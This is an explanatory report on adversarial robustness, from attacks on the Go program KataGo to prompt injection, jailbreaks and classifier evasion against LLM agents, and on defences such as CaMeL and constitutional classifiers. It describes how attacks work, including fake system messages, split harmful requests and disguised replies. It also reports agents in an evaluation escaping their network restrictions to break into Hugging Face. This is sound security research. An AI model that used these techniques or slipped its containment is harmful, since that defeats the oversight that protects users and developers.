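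People could adapt the idea better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which is so large that a human professional who received it would almost never lose to anyone. In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than the best humans. When the world's strongest professional played it in 2026, he received a two-stone head start and extra time to make the match roughly even, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

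Other players soon used cyclic attacks to beat several more leading programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until a program trained to attack KataGo found it. A skilled player could then learn the attack from game records.

### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games began from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker rarely won, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved networks. It then won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing a ring of stones.

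In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more thoroughly whether any straightforward defence would hold. They expected Go to be an easy case to defend because the program is already far better than humans, the attacker can only place a stone or pass, and becoming harder to beat does not conflict with playing well. The main attack is also simple enough to explain to a beginner.

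Tseng and colleagues first attacked KataGo's network from December 2023, which had been through a year of adversarial training. The original attacker never beat it, but further training raised the attacker's win rate to 92%, using 8% as much compute as it took to train that network. The researchers do not say how much KataGo was searching ahead when they measured this rate. Elsewhere they report that their retrained attacker won 65% of games when KataGo's search used 4,096 visits per move and 27% when it used 65,536.

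A second attacker, which started from an early version that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, found a new "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had looked lost survives. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is still well above human strength, but it worked much less often when KataGo looked further ahead.

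KataGo's lead developer, David Wu, added positions from both attacks to the program's training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against the May network. This attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, using a larger, more oblong ring.

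Tseng and colleagues built this last attacker by taking the one that Wang and colleagues had used against the May 2023 network and training it for another 293 GPU-days. (A GPU-day is one day's work by a single graphics processor, here a V100.) The cyclic attacker against the December network had needed 1,098 more GPU-days from the same starting point. Tseng and colleagues attribute that longer training mainly to a slower training schedule and bad luck, so the difference does not mean that KataGo had become easier to attack.

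Pelrine tried to copy these attacks by hand against the December network. The gift attack worked when KataGo barely looked ahead but failed at 256 visits and above. The December attacker's version of the ring took more than 20 attempts to succeed at 512 visits, while the larger ring succeeded on the third attempt at 4,096 visits. Adversarial training had made some versions of the attack hard for a person to carry out, but a skilled player could still use another.

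### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only what their makers think of, and they were a tiny part of KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a defender and an attacker in alternation, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and its original attacker. In each round, the defender trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new defender. After nine rounds, they had a final defender and one more attacker that no defender had trained against.

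At 16 visits or more, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Later attackers could generally still beat earlier defenders, so the two sides were not just cycling through the same strategies. The final attacker still won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

An outsider would not have nine rounds of practice against a system's earlier versions, so the researchers also trained two new attackers directly against the final defender. One started from the early version that had not learned the cyclic attack. It discovered its own cyclic attack, using less than 5% of the compute that went into the defender, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other attacker won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

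The table gives the main results. The last column compares the total compute used to train the attacker with the total used to train the KataGo version it faced. Both totals include compute inherited from earlier versions.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| | | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
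| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

The last column understates the compute used for attacks relative to hardening, because it compares them with the defender's total. The final defender's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 21,681 used to train KataGo to play Go before the hardening began. Hardening took the other 6,615, including the compute for all the attackers it trained against. The new attacker in the last two rows took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the total but 21% of the compute for hardening. The attack still took much less compute than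 the hardening, at least against a defender that looks ahead only 512 visits.

The 4% at 4,096 visits is the best result for the defence. But the last attacker in the series won more than half its games at the same setting, so the defender still had weaknesses that the new attackers failed to find. They might have found them with more training, since the original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Shah's doubt about knowing when a search has found everything applies here, because a developer who had tested only the two new attackers might have concluded that the program was safe at high search settings.

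### A different kind of network

The earlier defences all kept KataGo's basic network design, which passes information between neighbouring points on the board. A large ring might be hard for such a network to recognise. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* explains that the team expected a vision transformer to do better because it processes the whole board at once.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it played at the level of top human professionals at high search settings, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker had never played against a transformer but still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. An attacker given further training won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it got better at ordinary Go.

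This experiment changed the network's design without adding any adversarial training. It suggests that the weakness comes from self-play or from something that both kinds of network share. It is weaker evidence about how much compute an attack needs, because the attacker had used more than four times as much compute as the transformer, most of it inherited from the original attack on KataGo.

### Evidence in favour of the defence

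Tseng and colleagues also found that training a program to resist any one known attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, training the defender to resist the previous attacker took 8 GPU-days, and training the next attacker took 1,195. A developer who can update a program may therefore be able to patch an attack soon after it becomes public.

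The defences also seem to have reduced the number of attacks that work. The retrained cyclic attacker against the December 2023 network built almost the same shape in every game, whereas the original attacker had varied its shapes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that adversarial training had left it with fewer options. Deep search made a larger difference against the hardened programs too. The original attacker still won 72% of games against the undefended KataGo at 10 million visits, while the best attackers against the hardened versions won between 35% and 56% at 65,536. (The 35% comes from using the larger-ring attacker against the December 2023 network.)

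However, nine rounds of adversarial training made KataGo harder to beat mainly when it had time to look ahead. At only 256 visits, the new attacker was winning more than 60% of its games against the nine-round defender after 500 GPU-days. The original attacker had taken longer to reach that level against a KataGo with no adversarial training.

Adversarial training also made the program slightly weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the nine-round defender lost 66% of its games against the 2022 version it started from, although it remained far stronger than any human.

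### Why each fix stayed narrow

In the small game earlier, the developer failed because the training attacker never tried attack A3, or tried it too rarely. But KataGo practised against cyclic attacks repeatedly and still lost to new ones. Wu gives an explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players judge whether a group is safe partly by rules of thumb about the empty spaces it encloses. Those rules usually work, but they can fail when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in self-play, so the network applies what it learned from ordinary groups and misjudges whether the looped group is safe.

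People usually understand the exception after a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of many separate cases. There are an enormous number of these cases, which differ in the number of empty points next to each group, the size of the spaces inside it, and how many groups are fighting at once.

Some made-up numbers show the difficulty. Suppose ten features of a cyclic position matter and each can take three values, which gives 59,049 combinations. If the network learns to handle 100 of them by practicing against one attacker, nine attackers cover at most 900, or 1.5%. Covering them all would take at least 591 attackers. The nine attackers in the arms race took 568 GPU-days each on average, so 591 would take about 336,000 GPU-days, more than 15 times as much as KataGo's training up to 2022. If the network instead learned 6,561 combinations from each attacker, nine could be enough.

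Tseng and colleagues recommend improving both the attacks and the defender's training. More efficient ways to train varied attackers would allow a much larger collection of attacks, and better training methods might help the defender generalise from fewer of them. For generating attacks more efficiently, they mention relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed.

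They and Wang and colleagues also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with training against a population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league. The arms race used only one attacker at a time, each descended from the last, and all nine relied on rings. A league that keeps restarting its attackers might find more varied attacks, though the attacker that started without the cyclic attack soon discovered it anyway. Another suggestion is to use methods that aim more directly at a Nash equilibrium. Such methods have produced programs that beat professional poker players and others that play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Neither team tried any of these alternatives in Go.

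### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's training has continued. Its training website lists a very strong new network from April 2026, and volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games. KataGo has also released transformer networks, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. AI Sensei reports that these networks make fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but it does not mention cyclic attacks. The earlier transformer was defeated, so the new design may not solve the problem.

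Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples of them. But he considers the research problem "still unsolved". He expects that some unusual combination of features in a large enough ring will still fool the network.

His assessment fits the experiments, but judging known positions correctly is a weaker test than playing against a newly trained attacker. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not attack the larger type of network that KataGo began to release that month, because doing so would have required changes to their software. Their win rates are therefore not estimates for the networks of 2026.

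### How far the lesson carries over to language models

Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended uses of AI. A Go attacker can place a stone on at most 361 points, while someone attacking a chatbot can write almost anything. The rules of Go also settle who won each training game, whereas Self-RedTeam and AdvGame had to rely on language models to judge the outcome.

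One language-model result follows the same pattern. Guo and colleagues' hardened GPT-5-Mini resisted every attack in a fixed internal test, but an attacker trained against it kept making progress. In both cases, high scores against old attacks did little to predict how well the system would resist a new attacker that could learn.

Language models may also do better than KataGo, which learned only from Go positions and cannot use an explanation of what a ring is. A language model has been trained on text about deception, authority and fraud, so it may need far fewer examples to learn a general rule, such as not taking orders from text on a web page. It can also decline a suspicious request, whereas KataGo has to keep playing. If language models do generalise better, the estimate of hundreds of attackers is too pessimistic for them.

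The amount and variety of training also differed. Less than 1% of KataGo's self-play games began from cyclic positions, and the arms race produced only nine successive attackers. GPT-Red, a later attempt to train a far stronger attacker against many defenders, is closer to the larger and more varied collection of attacks that Tseng and colleagues recommended. The Go results show that adversarial training on a modest scale can fail even under favourable conditions, but they cannot show that training on GPT-Red's scale will fail.

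The Go attackers could also play as many games as they liked against a private copy of the program and query its network at every step, with nobody watching or cutting off their access. Users of a commercial chatbot usually lack this access. Restricting it protects a closed system only if attacks developed on open systems fail against it. In Go, cyclic attacks carried over, and people used them to beat FineArt, a program whose code has never been public.

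## The case for protection outside the model

AI agents act through other software, which can block an email or a payment whatever the model outputs. Some security researchers therefore want that software to provide the security, because they think no training result is good enough to rely on alone. KataGo has no such safeguard, so when it misjudges a ring of stones, no other program can stop it from playing the losing move.

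### Instructions and data in one stream

Their argument often starts with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. The attacker types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a name, and a badly written website lets the database run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

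Prompt injection may never have a complete cure, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. A model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. Developers can train it to favour the user's instructions, or mark outside text as data. Both make attacks less likely to work, but neither creates a firm boundary between instructions and data. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote the piece, advises developers to plan for an attacker who gains control of every tool the model can use. If they can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

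Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the other 1%. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. But if someone sent a similar injection to each of a million users' assistants and the same rate held, about 2,100 of them would follow it.

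A fixed rule can also stop attacks that nobody has seen yet. In the small game, the developer lost to attack A3 because the training attacker never tried it. If ordinary software prevents an assistant from emailing strangers, A3 can't make the assistant email one.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program. A separate checker compares every action the model requests with a written policy and blocks whatever the policy forbids. As long as the checker works, removing a permission never weakens an earlier restriction. Training offers no such guarantee, and in early tests GPT-6.2 resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra.

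### An email assistant under attack

Suppose an assistant can read a user's inbox and send email. A stranger could try to steal password-reset messages by emailing the user an instruction for the assistant to forward them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that this kind of theft needs access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, so removing any one of them prevents it.

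David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to those that person ought to have. After opening the stranger's email, the assistant could still summarise it but not search other messages or send anything. That would stop the theft, but it would also stop the assistant from carrying out a request such as "find Bob's address in my last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting".

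CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), can handle that request. It develops an idea from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, and uses two models:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends him the reminder.
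2. An interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. The second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted because it came from an email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against the user's policy. If it isn't a known, trusted address, the interpreter can ask the user for approval.

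Suppose the email contains the stranger's instruction. The program has no step that forwards password-reset messages, so the assistant won't forward them even if the instruction controls the second model's output. At worst, that model returns the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's original design would then have sent the reminder to the stranger. CaMeL's labels and policy check prevent this unless the user approves the false address.

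People do approve actions they shouldn't. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve a coding agent's actions. The researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. CaMeL also needs someone to write and update its policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a burden.

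### What strict designs cost

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent gives work to several others. The table shows the share of 949 attacked tasks in which the attack succeeded, and how many of 97 tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking.

| Model | Attacks that worked, without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Tasks completed, without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
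|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The few attacks that still worked all relied on one agent copying untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues responded by passing untrusted text between agents through a separate channel. No attack then succeeded, but most models completed fewer tasks, and GPT-5.5's completion rate fell to 66.0%.

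CaMeL had no measurable benefit for GPT-5.5 in this test and lowered its task completion rate by 13 percentage points. But the test used a fixed list of attacks, and CaMeL's guarantee matters mainly for attacks that aren't on the list. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

CaMeL also seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. On a second set of 112 industrial tasks, it reduced completion by 21.6 points on average across the five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. If an email says that the meeting notes are in another folder, an ordinary agent can look there, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for this.

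This is a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents, and the average plan needed about 40 branches, compared with 4 for simpler tool-using tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker still couldn't add new steps to the plan, but could influence which planned step the agent took, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. Checking a click against a policy is harder than checking an email's recipient, because the click's effect depends on what is on the screen.

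OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a blunter protection for people at higher risk, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing connections to give attackers fewer ways to extract data. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the setting turns off live browsing, agent mode, deep research and file downloads. Even with the setting on, a malicious instruction in an uploaded file can distort ChatGPT's answer.

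All these rules depend on the software that enforces them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation got around their network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did it through a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make internet requests on their behalf. Christodorescu and colleagues blame incomplete enforcement and do not conclude that containment is hopeless, though they admit that a complete barrier is difficult to build.

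### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Access rules do little when a user jailbreaks a model only to get text. If the user wants instructions for making a weapon, the reply itself is harmful, and there is no email or payment to block. Developers can instead add classifiers, which are separate models trained to recognise harmful requests and replies.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies. They generated the training examples from written rules about what to allow and forbid, so they can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating more examples. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

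Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, also found two ways past this design. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its reply so that it looked harmless without the prompt. The new system therefore reads each reply together with its prompt. To save money, it first uses a probe, a very simple classifier that works from the main model's internal activity. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores:

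$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A higher z means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of the system and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a high-risk flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

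| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The cost reduction is large, but there is weaker evidence that the final version is more robust. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 1.7 flaws, so finding only one could easily be luck.

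Classifiers are trained models and have blind spots too. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks that split requests and disguised replies cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

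Filters against prompt injection can disrupt the user's task as well as the attack. PromptGuard discards any email or document it flags, along with any information in it that the agent needs. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes a test in which an agent protected by PromptGuard completed 16% of its users' tasks while under attack. An agent trained to resist injections completed 58%, although PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks.

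A classifier can also check an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that an automated check would replace user approval by default in the company's coding agent. In the study where 13.6% of people refused the dangerous command, this check would have blocked 89% of such commands. An outside company tried 720 prompt injections against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none worked. Later that month, Willison's (2026) *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* reported an attack found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time.

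### Finding and patching new attacks

A developer can also limit the damage by fixing new attacks quickly. Suppose 100 people use a jailbreak on the first day and the daily number doubles after that. If the developer fixes it at the end of day 3, people will have used it 700 times. If the fix takes until the end of day 10, the total is 102,300. Patching cannot help the first victims, but it can stop a jailbreak the public has found from spreading much further.

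Developers often fix a weakness by changing the software around the model. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison lists more than a dozen products in which injections could steal data. The companies fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. In July 2026 he described a flaw in Claude's web-reading tool that let a malicious site collect a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed it by further restricting which links the tool could follow. Fixing a weakness through training can take longer. For example, it took about three months to train KataGo to resist one attacker.

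Fixing one product does not protect the others. Willison's posts describe data leaking through automatically loaded images in products from Salesforce in September 2025, Google in November 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. Users who connect tools from several companies may create a vulnerability that no single company can fix. David C warns against simply blocking known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword them endlessly. Watching for failed tool calls is more useful, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

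### How much harm may depend on the model

Developers who train models against attacks generally accept that other protections are also needed. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes protections at the "model, product, and system levels". In its GPT-Red announcement, OpenAI says it plans to use GPT-Red alongside human testers, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring.

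The reason to keep training the model is that every other layer of protection works better when the model itself resists attacks. If 40% of injections fool the model and an outside check misses a tenth of those, 4% get through. If training cuts the share that fool the model to 4%, only 0.4% get through, provided the check is no worse at catching the attacks that still fool the trained model. Layers help most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of their probe and a larger classifier overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, and that combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better.

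Christodorescu and colleagues agree that a robust model helps the other defences, but they don't want security to rely on the model alone. The dispute is over how much harm the model's own resistance should be relied on to prevent. Suppose two assistants each receive 10,000 injected emails and obey 21 of them (0.21%). If the first can only save drafts, its user finds 21 strange drafts. If the second can pay invoices without any other check, its user may lose 21 payments. The models are equally robust, but the NCSC's advice would rule out the second design unless its owner could accept an attacker using the payment tool directly.

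Nobody yet has a rule that prevents harm and keeps agents useful for open-ended work. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A coding agent often has to read and follow unfamiliar documentation, so a rule against following outside instructions would make it much less useful. Anthropic lets trained models and classifiers handle much of this risk, and made auto mode the default. Willison thinks auto mode is safer than asking people to approve every action, but he would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

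## Does resistance carry over to attacks not seen in training?

Most attacks on a public system will differ in some way from those in its training, so adversarial training is useful only as far as its effect carries over to new attacks. Suppose an agent has learned to ignore emails that tell it to disregard its user and forward a password. An attacker may change only the wording, or may try a new technique, such as telling the agent that it has finished the user's task and that forwarding the password is the next step. The attack may also come through a tool that nobody attacked during training, such as a calendar that receives invitations. Or it may occur in a different domain, such as programming, where the agent reads software manuals instead of emails.

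Supporters of adversarial training expect a model trained on enough varied attacks to learn a general rule, such as following instructions only from its user. Sceptics expect it to learn to resist only the attacks it was trained on, as the Go program KataGo learned to handle some rings of stones but kept losing to others.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attacks had near-zero success rates against most of these defences in their developers' own tests, but those tests mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or general attack programs not adapted to the defence.

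In each of the new attacks, the attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to decide what to try next. In one version, a language model proposes the texts and reinforcement learning updates its weights. In another, a language model keeps rewriting the most successful texts. A third uses the target model's gradients, and the researchers found it the least reliable. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

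Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they thought most likely to work against each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. The table gives the share of test cases in which the automated attacks succeeded. The tests vary between defences, so small differences in these shares mean little.

| Type of defence | Defence | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
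| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

Among the trained defences, MetaSecAlign had the most striking loss of robustness. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The adaptive search raised that to 96% on the same kind of task. Most of the successful attacks on trained defences imitated system messages. One attack on StruQ, for example, posed as a system notice that the software reading the model's output expected a "validation token" on the first line. The token was the word the attacker wanted the model to print.

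On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the human contestants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

This is strong evidence against training on attacks prepared in advance, the method all three trained defences used, but much weaker evidence against training with an attacker that keeps searching while the defender learns. Nasr and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that for image classifiers, only methods that searched for new attacks during training gave real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for.

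### Gemini and a tool left out of training

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on much stronger attacks than fixed templates. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe three steps:

1. They created varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email and had access to private data.
2. Attack programs searched for injections that made the model send the data to an attacker. Another program used these as seeds to produce thousands more.
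3. For each successful injection, they produced a safe response that ignored it and carried on with the user's task. They trained the model to give such responses, and added further training by reinforcement learning.

The training included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues then ran three attack programs directly against the finished model. TAP and Actor Critic write ordinary sentences, while Beam Search adds strings of random-looking text. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best injection made the model send out a passport number.

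| Attack | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email (in training) | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Calendar (held out) | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | Email (in training) | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Calendar (held out) | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email (in training) | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| | Calendar (held out) | 98.6% | 0% |

Across all six rows, the average fell from 89% to 42%. Resistance to Beam Search carried over completely to the calendar, resistance to Actor Critic carried over partly, and resistance to TAP hardly carried over at all. An attacker who found the best TAP injection could have reused it successfully in about 19 of every 20 calendar conversations, which makes it a systematic blind spot. The model failed against these new TAP attacks even though TAP had generated some of the attacks it was trained on.

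Unfamiliar tools alone did not defeat the model. Shi and colleagues also tested 1,799 prompts that contained injections written against Gemini 2.0 and used five tools absent from the attack training. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against the old model and 18% of the time against the new one. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped at this test.

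Gemini 2.5 is more capable than 2.0, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably made attacks in plain language more effective, because a model that follows instructions well can also follow an attacker's instructions. The training may therefore have helped more than the table suggests.

Adding a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, worked better. It reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the same warning had already reduced the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning. The warning may also stop users from sharing private information when they want to.

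### Why more attacks can teach less

If prepared attacks are too narrow, a developer can train a program to attack the model and collect every attack that succeeds. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each learned to write prompt injections against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer hijacked the model at least once in 33% of the tasks and produced 4,282 successful injections. PISmith did so in 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132, so it looked like the better source of training material.

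The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the markers between chat turns. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, could revise their injections over up to about 250 attempts per task. The most successful of the three hijacked the PISmith copy in 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%) and the RL-Hammer copy in 11 (27.5%).

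He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, and with a second training method in which the model imitates safe behaviour instead of learning from rewards. PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but apart from the first comparison, the differences were only one or two tasks. On Llama the collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671), so those setups are a poor test of whether size matters. The study shows that thousands of extra attacks can fail to help, but it is much weaker evidence that they do harm.

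These 40 tasks were harder than average because the researchers chose ones in which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen model. The percentages can be used to compare defences, but they do not estimate how often an agent would fail on ordinary tasks.

The explanation is probably mode collapse, which also affected early versions of GPT-Red. Suppose an attacker writes eight injections. Six use a familiar trick that works 50% of the time, and two use a new trick that works 40% of the time. The average reward is 0.475. The new trick scores below that average, so training makes it rarer, even though it exposes a weakness that the developer has not yet found. The attacker keeps succeeding, but nearly all of its successes train the defender against the same familiar trick.

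Both programs had features meant to prevent this, but those features affected how the attacks were worded. PISmith rewards unpredictable word choices, and largely stops doing so once its attacks succeed often enough. RL-Hammer can reward injections for differing from one another, and its developers found that it made them differ by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Help Net Security suggests that buyers of AI agents ask how many distinct techniques the testing covered, because a count of successful attacks mostly measures the amount of testing.

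### A reward for new techniques

PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built in response, gives the attacker an additional reward of

$$r_{\text{new}} = S \times (1 - E)$$

where S is 1 if the injection hijacks the agent and 0 otherwise. E measures how fully the known techniques explain the injection, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The system works it out as follows:

1. A language model describes the technique behind each successful injection, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
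2. An algorithm condenses these descriptions into 32 basic techniques. One is to pretend that the task is finished and then reset the agent's instructions. Another is to disguise the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list.
3. For each new injection, the algorithm picks the basic techniques that best match it, alone or in combination. A second language model grades how well they explain the injection, which gives E.
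4. Every 25 training steps, the system rebuilds the list. It keeps the old techniques, so the attacker cannot earn the reward by returning to one of them.

In the example of the eight injections, suppose each success with the new trick earns a bonus of 0.5. The new trick then earns 0.6 on average and the familiar one 0.5, so training makes the new trick more common. Once the trick is on the list, the bonus disappears and the attacker has to find another trick to earn it again. Failed attacks earn no bonus, so the attacker gains nothing by writing strange text that doesn't work.

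The next table compares the three collections. The last four columns give the share of the 40 tasks in which the most successful of the three unseen attacks worked.

| Source of training attacks | Injections gathered on Qwen | Qwen, rewards | Qwen, imitation | Llama, rewards | Llama, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
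| PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Training against PIPETTE's attacks produced the best defender in every setup. The variety of these attacks seems the most likely reason, but PIPETTE also collected the most attacks and trained on 12 tasks at a time, while the other two methods trained on four. He et al. do not claim that a lack of variety is the only cause of the differences. Nobody has checked PIPETTE's grades for new techniques against human judgement.

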